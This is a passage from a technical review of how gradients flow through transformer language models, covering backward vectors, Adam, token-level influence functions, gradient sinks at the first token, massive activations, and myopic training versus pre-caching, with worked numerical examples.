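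To test this, Katz and colleagues read the backward vectors with the Logit Lens, a method that treats an internal vector as the final one and converts it into token probabilities. In most layers, the new answer was among the least probable tokens in the last token's backward vector, so subtracting the vector promotes that answer. The pattern was weaker in the first few layers, where the Logit Lens is also less reliable for ordinary activations. Katz and colleagues then based an editing method on the shift.

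The shift is better understood as a move towards a family of related tokens than towards the new answer alone. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) compares the gradient at the logits of GPT-2 models before and after a projection based on the output matrix, using the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." The two gradients are poorly aligned. After the projection, much of the weight for "1907" goes to nearby years, and some of the weight for "May" goes to lookalikes such as "Mayhem".

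The proof also treats each position on its own. With several positions, the output at position i moves by

−η Σ (x(i) · x(j)) δ(j), over all positions j.

In the 2×2 example, position 2's contribution reversed the direction in which the second entry of position 1's output shifted. This kind of interference should be weak in the CounterFact prompts, where most backward vectors are almost zero. It could be much stronger under the summed loss, which gives every position its own prediction.

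### Attention weights, newer models and longer texts

*Backward Lens* covers only MLP weights, short factual prompts and plain gradient descent. The new answer for each prompt is deliberately false, so the models give it little probability and the gradient starts out larger than it would for the many easily predicted tokens in ordinary text. The models also got about 84% of the original facts wrong, mostly by predicting words like "a" or "the".

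In *Reversed Attention*, Katz and Wolf (2024) extend the analysis to the query, key, value and output matrices, with experiments on GPT-2, OPT, GPT-J and Llama2-7B. They arrange a head's score gradients in a table with one row per query and one column per key.

In one example, Katz and Wolf gave GPT2-small the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" with "tomato" as the target. In a head at layer 11, the row for "of" dominated the table. A training step would move the query at "of" towards the key of "tomato" and away from the key of the line break at the start. If Katz and Wolf number layers from zero, layer 11 is the last layer, where one prediction gives the queries at all other positions a gradient of exactly zero. The concentration in one row would then be less informative than it looks.

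The rank bound follows from algebra, so it applies to any newer model. The pattern of backward vectors in GPT2-xl is an empirical result, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on a recent model. The closest work is by Chen and colleagues, who measured gradients by position under the summed loss. Key and value gradients peaked sharply at the first token, while query gradients stayed fairly flat and MLP gradients peaked much less. These results neither confirm nor contradict the GPT2-xl pattern, because that pattern was measured on single predictions.

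*DAGER* (2024) uses the structure of this sum to attack federated learning, in which participants share gradients instead of their private text. When a batch has fewer tokens than the model's vectors have entries, the gradient of an attention matrix normally spans all the inputs that went into it, even if their contributions partly cancel and make the gradient smaller. An attacker can therefore test every token in the vocabulary against the gradient and reconstruct the text. The attack recovered batches of up to 128 sequences almost perfectly, on models including GPT-2 and Llama-2.

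The other result comes from compression, where some methods use gradients to decide which directions of a matrix to keep. Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026), in *Complete-SVD*, compare several of these methods on Mistral-7B, Llama 3-8B and Qwen3-8B. GFWSVD uses a limited number of gradients that are already summed over whole sequences, while KFAC-SVD uses token-level statistics, which reduces the problem of low rank. With Llama 3-8B compressed to 90% of its size, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 2,570 with GFWSVD and 8.8 with KFAC-SVD, compared with 6.1 for the original model. The two methods differ in other ways, so low rank may not explain the whole gap.

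### What Adam changes

Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it, not plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides that average by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Katz and colleagues note that this leaves the backward vectors unchanged. It does change the rank of the update and the relative sizes of its parts.

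On its first step, Adam moves each weight by about the same amount, so only the sign of each gradient entry matters. In the 2×2 example, the summed gradient, (2, 0); (−1, 1), becomes (1, 0); (−1, 1). Position 1 alone would have given (1, −1); (1, −1), and position 2 alone would have given the opposite, so the two separate steps add up to zero rather than to the actual update. An Adam step therefore doesn't split into the steps that each position would have produced on its own, unless one holds the divisors fixed.

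The rank can rise as well. Suppose the divisors computed from past gradients are 6, 2, 3 and 2 for the four weights. Dividing position 1's contribution, (6, −2); (3, −1), by them gives (1, −1); (1, −0.5), which has rank two instead of one. The running average also includes gradients from earlier batches, each with its own directions.

### Splitting a training example's influence by token

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a given sequence were added to its training data. The estimate is the product of the gradient of the output of interest, the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, and the gradient of the training sequence's loss. The inverse matrix rescales the gradient, so the rank bound no longer holds, much as with Adam. In practice, low-rank approximations of the rescaled gradients can still be accurate. Grosse and colleagues stored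 them as rank-32 approximations for a 52-billion-parameter model and found negligible error in the influence estimates.

The training gradient is a sum over positions, so the influence score is too. Grosse and colleagues use this to highlight the influential parts of a training sequence, based on the MLP weights alone. They warn that a token's share of the score is not the influence of the token itself. The input x(i) contains information from all earlier tokens, and δ(i) contains gradient from the position's own prediction and later ones. If a model gathers information at punctuation marks, for example, a comma could get a large share even though removing it would change little.

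There are two ways to divide the same total. Suppose a training sequence, "The cat sat down", has the following influence on some output, with invented numbers:

| Position | Loss for "cat" | Loss for "sat" | Loss for "down" | Share by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| sat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share by loss | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

"The" has the largest share if we divide the gradient by position, but only 1 of its 6 units comes from its own prediction. If we divide by loss instead, the prediction of "down" contributes the most. In the last MLP, each position affects only its own prediction, so only the diagonal would be nonzero and the two divisions would agree. They can differ greatly in earlier layers.

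The highlighting is easy to misread because even a position's own prediction is about the next token. If "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the highlight falls on "President". Grosse and colleagues also found the signs of individual tokens' influences hard to interpret.

They therefore offer two alternatives. The first, the influence of an output token, is its share by loss. To compute it, they move the weights slightly in the direction that the influence calculation gives for the output of interest, and measure how much the log-probability of each training token changes. This takes one extra forward pass for the whole sequence. The second, the influence of an input token, is the effect of rescaling its embedding. They tested both on the prompt "Water is composed of", with the answer "hydrogen and oxygen". In the most influential training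 sequence, "water" had the highest influence as an input and "hydrogen" as an output. This result is much easier to interpret than the share by position.

Later methods also tend to score tokens by their own losses. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the absolute difference between each training token's log-probabilities under two updated versions of the model, which discards the sign. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) samples many sets of weights near the trained ones and measures how the losses of two tokens vary together. In Pythia-2.8B, this linked words with their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals with their spellings.

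Sensible-looking links don't show that the scores predict the effect of training. Kreer and colleagues tested this directly on whole sequences by fine-tuning a small model, Pythia-14M, on 100 random subsets of the data. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.11 for their method and 0.22 for the one Grosse and colleagues use, with standard deviations above 0.1. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled data and found that influential examples are relevant on average but do not always contain the property under study. When a sequence's score is divided among its tokens, the token scores can be no more reliable than the sequence score.

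## Why the first and last tokens receive the most gradient

Averaged over many prompts, the gradient of a single prediction is usually largest at the first few tokens and at the last token, which is the target position. The causal mask and the residual connection produce a version of this pattern even in a transformer with random weights. Training changes the pattern's shape and adds a separate effect at the first token, which receives a large share of the attention in many heads.

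### Two layers of uniform attention

An untrained model has random queries and keys, so its attention scores are close to zero and softmax gives almost equal weight to every token that the mask allows. Position i then attends to each token from 1 to i with a weight of about 1/i. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives where the gradient goes under this uniform attention. It follows only the value path, because the key path becomes negligible in a wide untrained model.

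Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and leave out the residual connections for now. With one layer, the last position gives every token a weight of 1/1,000, so all tokens get the same share of its gradient. With two layers, the gradient moves from position 1,000 to some position k, with a weight of 1/1,000, and then from k to token j, with a weight of 1/k. Position k can lie anywhere from j to 1,000, so

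share of token j = (1/1,000) × [1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/1,000].

For token 1, the sum in brackets runs over all 1,000 positions and comes to 7.49, so token 1 gets 7.49 thousandths of the gradient. Token 500 gets 0.69 thousandths. Token 1,000 gets 0.001 thousandths, because its sum has a single term, 1/1,000. Token 1's sum is larger because every position in the text can pass gradient on to it, while only position 1,000 can pass any to token 1,000.

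Each additional layer repeats the same step and pushes the gradient further towards the start. The causal mask alone would therefore give the first token the most gradient and the last token almost none.

### What the residual connection adds

The residual connection lets gradient stay where it is. Let each layer combine the residual vector and the attention output with weights of 1 − α and α. (A real layer adds them without such weights, but dividing out the overall growth gives this form.) With α = 0.5 and two layers, a quarter of the gradient stays put in both layers, half goes through attention in exactly one layer, and a quarter goes through attention in both. For the last token this gives

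0.25 + 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.000001 = 0.2505.

The last token's share rises from a millionth to a quarter. The table gives the shares in thousandths, so an even split would be 1 for every token. The last row shows the same calculation for a deeper model in which attention contributes only 5% per layer.

| Model | Token 1 | Token 500 | Token 999 | Token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, no residual | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
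| 2 layers, no residual | 7.49 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 2 layers, α = 0.5 | 2.37 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 250.5 |
| 24 layers, α = 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 292 |

With residual connections, the first and last tokens receive the most gradient. Each token's share falls continuously from the first token to token 999, the second-last, which receives the least. The share then jumps at the last token.

### The closed form

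Chowdhury turns this calculation into a formula for any depth. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, and let H be the number of layers. For a long text without residual connections, the share relative to an even split is

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!.

With two layers this is ln(1/x), which is 0.69 halfway through the text, as in the table. It rises without limit as x approaches zero. With residual connections, the last token gets an extra share of (1 − α)^H, however long the text is, and every token gets

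Σ C(H, r) α^r (1 − α)^(H−r) (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r − 1)!, for r from 1 to H.

Here r is the number of layers in which the gradient goes through attention, and C(H, r) counts the ways to choose those layers.

Along routes that use attention in every layer, the share of gradient reaching the middle of the text shrinks like 1/(H − 1)!, and Chowdhury describes the middle as a "dead zone". For 24 layers, (H − 1)! is about 2.6 × 10²², so these routes alone would leave the middle almost no gradient. Routes that use attention in only one layer have no factorial and give every position the same share. Chowdhury acknowledges that such mixed routes raise the middle's share, and in the last row of the table, token 500 receives more than half of an even share.

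The peak at the last token is also not guaranteed. Its share of the gradient doesn't depend on the length of the text, but it shrinks with depth. With 24 layers, (1 − α)^H is 0.29 for α = 0.05 and only 0.00000006 for α = 0.5. Whether the last token stands out therefore depends on how much attention adds to the residual stream in each layer, which the assumption of uniform attention doesn't specify.

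In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, the formula's predictions for the positions in a 2,048-token text had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measured gradient. Removing the rotary position encoding made almost no difference, because rotating random queries and keys doesn't change the distribution of their dot products. The encoding has little effect until training gives the vectors some structure.

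### What training changes

Chowdhury also measured the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B on 200 documents. Both ends still had the largest gradients, and the ratio between the highest and lowest points grew from about 100 to about 1,000. Training spread the peak at the end over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens and added sharp spikes. When the text consisted of 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents, the spikes fell on the boundaries between excerpts, so the trained model had learned to route information through those points. In a short training run from random weights, such spikes appeared within about 50 steps.

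These measurements use the gradient of the sum of all the logits at the last position, which is easy to compute but is not the gradient of a loss. Raising every logit by the same amount changes the sum but not the loss, because the probabilities stay the same. The difference hardly matters in an untrained model, where a gradient in any direction spreads over the positions in the same way. In a trained model, the gradient of a real loss could spread quite differently.

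All positions share one set of weights and have no learning rates of their own, so Chowdhury's conclusion that learning is also slower in the middle of a text doesn't follow. In addition, the summed loss includes a prediction at every position, so a token in the middle is the last token for its own prediction and gets the full benefit of the residual connection there.

### Predicting the profile of a trained model

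Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on trained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They measured gradients in ten public models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the model's most probable next token and computed the gradient of its probability with respect to every input embedding. They then averaged the lengths of these gradients over 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens.

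This measure is very close to the gradient of a single prediction's loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so for the same token its gradient is the gradient of the probability divided by minus the probability. That divisor is the same at every position, so the two profiles have the same shape within one prompt. Their averages over prompts differ because the two measures weight confident and unconfident predictions differently.

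To predict the profile, Herasimchyk and colleagues use attention rollout, a method that multiplies the attention tables of all layers together. Each layer contributes

R = (1 − λ) I + λ A,

where A is an average attention table, I is the table in which every position keeps its own information, and λ is the weight of attention, like α above. The last row of the product is the predicted profile. The new element is that λ varies by layer. They estimate it from how long the attention output is compared with the residual vector and how far the two reinforce each other. If the attention output is a tenth as long as the residual vector and at right angles to it, for example, λ is 0.052.

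The experiments tested three rules for λ on 30 combinations of model and text, using three collections of text. The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of prompt length.

| Rule for λ | Mean error | In a prompt of 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 0.62 | 159 tokens |
| Equal weights (λ = 0.5) | 0.60 | 154 tokens |
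| Measured in each layer | 0.09 | 23 tokens |

The measured rule cuts the error by about 85%. The other two rules fail because they assign nearly all the influence to the first token, which doesn't happen in trained models.

Assuming that later positions tend to attend to later tokens, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that three factors shape the profile. The causal mask moves influence towards the start with each layer. A stronger residual connection keeps more of it at the end, and a positional encoding that favours recent tokens also moves it towards the end. ALiBi has this effect both before and after training because it lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

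In real models, the three forces often give the first and last tokens more influence than those in the middle, but they don't guarantee it. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the last of three tokens puts 98% of its attention on the middle one, which ends up with 84% of the influence.

The prediction depends on training as well as architecture. The values of λ come from trained models, and for models with rotary encoding the tables also include the trained values and output matrices. The five ALiBi models provide the cleanest test because their tables contain only the mask and the distance penalty. The error for these models was between 0.02 and 0.19, so a calculation that ignores the words of the prompt can come close to the average profile. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the method still had the smallest error for every model, but for BLOOM-7B its error was only slightly below that of equal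 weights (0.14 against 0.15).

Two further checks support the theory. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention unit by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models, and predicted how the shares of the first and last 26 positions would change. They got the direction right in all 24 comparisons, but the changes were generally smaller than predicted, and four were too small to distinguish from zero. They also measured influence directly, by setting one token's embedding to zero and recording the change in the logit. The average profiles from this test and from the gradient differed by only 0.06. Because this agreement is between averages, the gradient can still be a poor estimate of an individual token's influence in a particular prompt.

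The rise towards the last token also depends on the layer. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured this in four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, on windows of ten words. It used layer conductance, which multiplies the gradient at a layer by the change in the activation as the input grows from zero to its real value. In early layers, the last two words had 30% to 40% of the total, compared with the 20% they would have if it were spread evenly. Their share rose with depth until the last token had almost all of the total.

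That endpoint follows from the architecture, since no attention comes after the last layer. The profiles hardly changed when Rahimi and colleagues scrambled the words, with correlations above 0.99, so an average profile mostly reflects the model rather than the sentence. Word type did make some difference. Words like "the" and "of" mattered more when they were recent, while nouns and verbs kept more of their importance at the start of the window.

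### From attention sinks to gradient sinks

In trained models, the first token has a further advantage because many heads give it a large part of their attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the most attention of any token in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used models. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights have to add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and attending to a token whose value is close to zero lets the head add almost nothing to the residual stream.

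Each position that attends to the first token also returns gradient to it. Under the summed loss, every later position has gradient to send back, both from its own prediction and from later ones. For one head, the gradient at the value of token s is

Σ a(t, s) g(t), over all positions t from s onwards,

where a(t, s) is the attention weight and g(t) is the backward vector at the head's output at t. Chen and colleagues call the resulting concentration a gradient sink.

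The effect is defined by the ratio of the gradient's length at the first token to its average length over the next 31 tokens. Both are measured at the tokens' vectors as they enter an attention unit, just after normalisation. The median ratio across layers was typically between 10 and 100, both in models trained for the study and in public ones such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Their main theorem links the gradient to the total attention that a token receives, M = Σ a(t, s). It treats each g(t) as a common part μ plus noise. Let S be the sum of the squared attention weights, σ² a limit on the average squared length of the noise, and ρ a limit on how strongly the noise at two positions is related. Then the average squared length of the value gradient lies between

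M² ‖μ‖² and M² ‖μ‖² + σ² S + ρ (M² − S).

The total grows in proportion to M if the later positions send back similar gradients, but only as √S if their gradients are unrelated. The lower bound is useful only when μ isn't zero, and a shared μ for all positions is a modelling assumption, not something Chen and colleagues measured.

Suppose each position in a 1,000-token text gives half of its attention to token 1 and spreads the other half evenly over all tokens up to and including itself. Token 1 then has M ≈ 504 and √S ≈ 16, while token 16 has M ≈ 2.1 and √S ≈ 0.13. The value gradient is about 240 times larger at token 1 than at token 16 if the later gradients are identical, and about 130 times larger if they are unrelated. An attention sink of this strength therefore produces a gradient sink in either case.

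The causal mask alone does not make the first token's gradient 10 to 100 times larger than that of the next 31 tokens. With uniform attention over 2,048 tokens and backward vectors of equal length, the ratio is 1.6 if the vectors are identical and 4.3 if they are unrelated. The larger ratios therefore need a learned attention sink or some other source of concentration.

Gradient contributions add up differently on the value, key and query paths. On the value path, the attention weights that scale them are all positive. On the key path, contributions can have either sign, so they cancel more easily. This is consistent with the larger value gradient that Chen and colleagues measured at the first token. A query's gradient comes only from its own position's attention, so it doesn't accumulate contributions from other positions.

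### How normalisation damps the gradient

Massive activations, which are entries of the residual vector far larger than those at other tokens, also occur at the first token. In a pre-norm model they have little direct effect on the next attention unit or MLP, because normalisation rescales the vector before it reaches either one, but they strongly affect the backward pass.

RMSNorm divides a vector x by its root mean square, so doubling x leaves the output the same. A small step of fixed size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, and therefore changes the output less. Chen and colleagues derive the limit

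gradient at x ≤ (largest gain / root mean square of x) × gradient at the normalised output,

where both gradients stand for their lengths. Suppose that all gains are 1, and that a gradient of length 50 reaches the normalised vector of the first token while one of length 1 reaches that of an ordinary token. If the root mean square is 100 at the first token and 1 at the ordinary one, at most 0.5 gets through to the residual stream at the first token, and up to 1 at the ordinary token. The gradient sink disappears on its way back through the normalisation.

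In measurements of trained models, the gradient at the first token was far larger at the normalised input of an attention unit than in the residual stream above it. Yet the gradient in the residual stream was about the same length below the layer as above it, because normalisation shrank the gradient passing back through it more strongly when the activation was longer. A gradient sink therefore occurs at one place in the layer, and a researcher who measures the residual stream at the same token may see nothing unusual.

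Chen and colleagues also propose that massive activations develop during training in response to the gradient sink, and that they keep the gradient stable. The formula shows that large activations damp the gradient, but it doesn't explain why training would produce them, since the loss has no term that favors small gradients. One possible reason is that activations with large gradients may grow faster. The gradient that comes back through RMSNorm is almost exactly perpendicular to x, and a step perpendicular to a vector makes it longer. But training changes activations indirectly, through weights that all tokens share, so this mechanism is only plausible.

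### Reducing the gradient without removing the sink

If gradient sinks cause massive activations, then weakening the gradient should shrink the activations even when the attention sink remains. Chen and colleagues tested this with a change they call V-scale, which multiplies each value v by

φ = ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C),

where C starts at the typical squared length of a value and training can adjust it. Values much longer than this pass through almost unchanged. The value at an attention sink is usually small, so V-scale shrinks it, and shrinks the gradient that returns through it. If ‖v‖² is a tenth of C, for example, 26% of the gradient along the direction of v gets through, and 9% of the rest.

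In matched models with 0.3 billion parameters, the median gradient-sink ratio was 40.3 without V-scale and 5.6 with it. The attention sinks remained with V-scale, and were slightly stronger in several layers, but the activations at the first token were clearly smaller.

V-scale changes the forward pass as well, so this result alone can't show that the gradient is responsible. The backward-only control solves that problem with a stop-gradient. It computes

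stop(v) + φv − stop(φv),

where stop() marks the values that block gradient. In the forward pass the last two terms cancel and leave v. In the backward pass only the middle term counts, so the gradient shrinks exactly as it does under V-scale. For this control, Chen and colleagues kept C at its starting value, about 52 for the model with 0.3 billion parameters. The massive activations shrank about as they had with V-scale, and substantial attention sinks remained.

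This is strong evidence that the gradient on the value path helps create massive activations. However, the control trains the model on a gradient that is no longer the gradient of its loss. The weights that produce the values also learn more slowly from tokens with small values, which could separately affect the activations. Chen and colleagues ran the control at only one model size.

The larger models, with a billion parameters, show why anyone would want to remove massive activations:

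| Measure | Standard model | With V-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 22.84 | 22.83 |
| Finding one fact among several, 2,048 tokens | 65.0% | 71.6% |
| The same, with activations stored in 8 bits at one fixed scale | 2.8% | 56.0% |

A fixed 8-bit scale has to cover the largest activation, so a few huge entries leave very little precision for everything else.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues for the opposite order, in which massive activations cause attention sinks. In the models it studies, massive activations appear abruptly at one layer, and attention sinks only in the layers after it. From that layer on, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the text, so its keys and queries are very similar across inputs.

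The two accounts partly concern different things, since one describes the order of events during training and the other describes the order of layers in a finished model. But the V-scale models kept their attention sinks while their activations shrank, so very large activations don't seem to be necessary for sinks, though they may help form them in standard models.

### Gated attention

Gated attention, a more widely used change, weakens the attention sink itself. It multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the attending position. When a head's output isn't needed, these numbers can be close to 0, so the head doesn't have to attend to the first token instead. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites earlier work in which such a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%,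 and notes that Qwen3-Next uses gated attention.

The gate also acts on the backward pass. Gradient on its way from position t to a value has to pass through the gate at t, which multiplies it by the same numbers. Kim and colleagues show that this replaces the total attention M in the upper bound on the value gradient with a smaller total, in which each weight counts only as far as the gate is open. In a gated Qwen model with a billion parameters, they held the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed and recomputed the first token's value gradient without the gate. The gate reduced it substantially in every layer. That is close to what the algebra guarantees, so the more informative comparison is between two versions of Pythia-410M, one trained with the gate and one without:

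| Measure at the first token | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention received | 0.084 | 0.013 |
| Value gradient relative to the other tokens | 25.4 | 5.67 |
| Size of the massive activation | 320 | 67.4 |

All three fall together, which fits the causal chain that Chen and colleagues propose but can't confirm it, because the gate changes the attention, the forward pass and the gradient at once. The backward-only control is the better test of cause.

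The gated model's remaining ratio of 5.67 also doesn't mean that it still has a gradient sink. Kim and colleagues compare the first token with all the other tokens, most of which have far fewer positions after them. With uniform attention over 512 tokens, the ratio would be about 7 for identical gradients and about 20 for unrelated ones, both higher than the gated model's. For the same reason, its ratio isn't comparable with the 5.6 from V-scale, which is relative to the next 31 tokens.

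### What carries over to one prediction

All the gradient-sink ratios come from the summed loss. Chen and colleagues also sum the gradients at each position over a whole batch, 512 sequences for the public models, before measuring the length of the result. If the gradients at the first token point the same way in every sequence while those at other positions are unrelated, this step alone raises the ratio by a factor of √512, or about 23. Nobody knows how much it raised the measured ratios, so a ratio of 40 can't be used as an estimate for one text, let alone for one prediction.

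With a single prediction's loss, only the target position sends gradient back through the last layer's attention, so earlier tokens don't accumulate gradient from many later positions there. On the value path, each token receives gradient in proportion to its attention weight, so the first token has no advantage if attention is uniform. If the target position gives half of its attention to token 1 and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 other tokens, the value gradient at token 1 is about 1,000 times larger than at any other earlier token. The gradient can therefore be even more concentrated than under the summed loss, but this depends on the target position's attention and can vary between predictions and heads.

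In lower layers, the first token again accumulates some gradient, because the gradient has by then spread from the target position to many others, and each of them passes part of its share to the first token. This also happens in the two-layer calculation at the start of the section, where token 1 got 7.49 thousandths of one prediction's gradient because the total attention it receives under uniform weights is 7.49. A learned attention sink strengthens this process, although gradients from different positions may cancel.

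The peak at the last token, by contrast, appears in the gradient of a single prediction's loss and largely vanishes when the losses are summed over all positions. Each position is then the last token for its own loss, so the residual connection favours all of them equally. The final position of the text is even at a disadvantage, since it receives no gradient from later losses. This is why studies of gradient sinks report a spike only at the first token, while those that follow one prediction find a rise at both ends.

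Normalisation damps the gradient in the same way whichever loss starts the backward pass, because the damping depends only on activations from the forward pass. Even when one prediction sends a large gradient to the first token's normalised vector, that token's massive activations keep most of it from reaching the residual stream.

The Messi prompt from *Backward Lens* is consistent with this account. Its backward vector at the first token was less than a fifth as long as those at "Messi" and "for". One six-token prompt is weak evidence, and the paper doesn't report the gradient at the normalised input, where a sink would appear. But the prompt shows that the first token doesn't stand out in every prediction, even though it does in averages over many prompts.

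## What earlier positions learn from later losses

In ordinary training, an earlier position receives gradient from its own loss and from the loss at every later position. The most direct way to find out the effect of the later losses is to block their gradient throughout training and compare the result with an ordinary model. Two studies have done this on natural text, and blocking raised the loss by 0.12 in one and by 0.76 in the other.

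### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A model's activations at one position often contain information about tokens several places ahead. Wu and colleagues propose two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at a position that doesn't help that position's own prediction, because the gradient from later losses has trained it to do so. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features most useful for a position's own prediction also happen to help later ones.

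After "37 × 54", predicting the equals sign takes no multiplication, so any multiplication at "54" is pre-caching. In a football report, recognising the topic helps predict both the next word and words fifty places later, so the model can learn to recognise it without any gradient from the later words.

Only the gradient terms that pair a position with the loss at a later position can train a model to pre-cache. Myopic training removes these terms by applying a stop-gradient to earlier hidden states, which later positions can still read.

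A model with one weight, w, and two positions shows the effect. Position 1 computes h = 2w and predicts h. Position 2 adds half of h to w and predicts the sum, which is also 2w. The correct answers are 1 and 5, and the loss is the squared error. Ordinary training minimises (2w − 1)² + (2w − 5)². Myopic training treats h as a fixed number when it calculates position 2's gradient, so that gradient includes only half of w's effect on position 2's prediction.

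| Training | Final w | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Myopic | 1.17 | 1.78 | 7.11 | 8.89 |

The myopic model does better at position 1 and worse at position 2. Wu and colleagues call the difference in total loss, here 0.89, the myopia gap. They define weights as myopic if, with the past held fixed, no change to the weights each position uses itself would lower the losses. They prove that myopic training converges to such weights when the loss is strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a single smooth bowl), but a transformer's loss is not strongly convex.

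A small gap can occur even with a lot of pre-caching, because the gap is the difference between two amounts that may both be large. In the example, the 0.89 is a 3.11 increase in loss at position 2 minus a 2.22 decrease at position 1. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure the local myopia bonus. They train a new model that reads its past hidden states from a frozen, ordinary model, so each position is trained only for its own prediction. The bonus is the resulting drop in loss.

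### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should clearly help. Each position n receives a random number x(n) and a switch that is on with probability p. The correct output is x(n) if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if it is on. Computing sin(10x(n)) at position n doesn't help produce the output there, but it helps at later positions. If a two-layer model stores each sine in its first layer, its second layer only has to add up ten stored numbers. Without stored sines, the second layer has to compute all ten at once.

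The table gives the loss divided by p. A model that always outputs zero when the switch is on would score about 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models barely improve on that baseline. The ordinary models solve the task even at p = 0.01, where any given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed. To see how, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes, which are linear models that predict a quantity from the activations. In the ordinary models, they could recover sin(10x(n)) from position n's own vector after the first layer.

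The gradient from later losses can therefore train a model to prepare even for a need that rarely arises. The task doesn't measure how often language has this structure, since Wu and colleagues designed it so that breadcrumbs would help little.

Multiplication is a less artificial case. Wu and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got 99% of the answers exactly right and the myopic model got 26%. Padding the numbers with extra zeros improved the ordinary model but hurt the myopic one, whose accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model uses the padding positions for intermediate calculations. Myopic training does not encourage this, because predicting the next zero is trivial.

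### How much ordinary text needs

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 model from random weights on 4.6 million 64-token passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Reads its past from the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to the past lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps 94% of that benefit, so small GPT-2 can get nearly all of its gain from context on these short passages without pre-caching. The gap of 0.12 still gives the myopic model a 13% higher perplexity. As in the two-position example, the myopic model is slightly better at the start of a text and falls behind as the past grows longer. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the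 current one.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of public models, and found that the gap increased with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They started from published checkpoints rather than random weights, and fine-tuned them on 640 million tokens with either ordinary or myopic training. Each myopic model therefore began with whatever pre-caching it had learned in ordinary pretraining, and the gap depends partly on how much of this the fine-tuning erased. The larger models also used smaller batches, so they had more updates in which to erase it, about 156,000 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model compared with about 20,000 for the 70-million-parameter model. Larger models plausibly pre-cache more, but these results don't establish how much more.

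Wu and colleagues also split the gradient at successive checkpoints of Pythia-410M's ordinary training. The part from each position's own loss was always larger than the part from later losses. But size is a poor measure of importance here. In the sine task, the gradient from a position's own loss doesn't train the model to store the sine there, however large that gradient is.

To study the possible conflict between the two roles, Monea and colleagues built a model that separates them. It inserts an extra slot after every token and makes the prediction there. Later positions can read these extra slots only within a window of 64 tokens, but they can read the slots that hold the text at any distance. The design lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion.

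Part of the improvement comes from the extra computation. In a control model with the same number of slots, each extra slot both makes the prediction and stores information for later positions. That model improved on the standard transformer by 0.021 and 0.048 at the same two sizes. Separating the roles therefore adds about 0.02, and this gain changes little across the five sizes tested. Together with the small bonus in GPT-2, this suggests that the two roles do conflict, but only mildly.

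Monea and colleagues also measured, for each position, the ratio of the gradient's size from the loss k tokens ahead to its size from the position's own loss. At the text slots of their model, this ratio was higher than in a standard transformer at every distance up to 512 tokens. Some of this difference follows from the design, because the position's own loss is computed at the extra slot and its gradient can reach the text slot only through attention.

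### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradient

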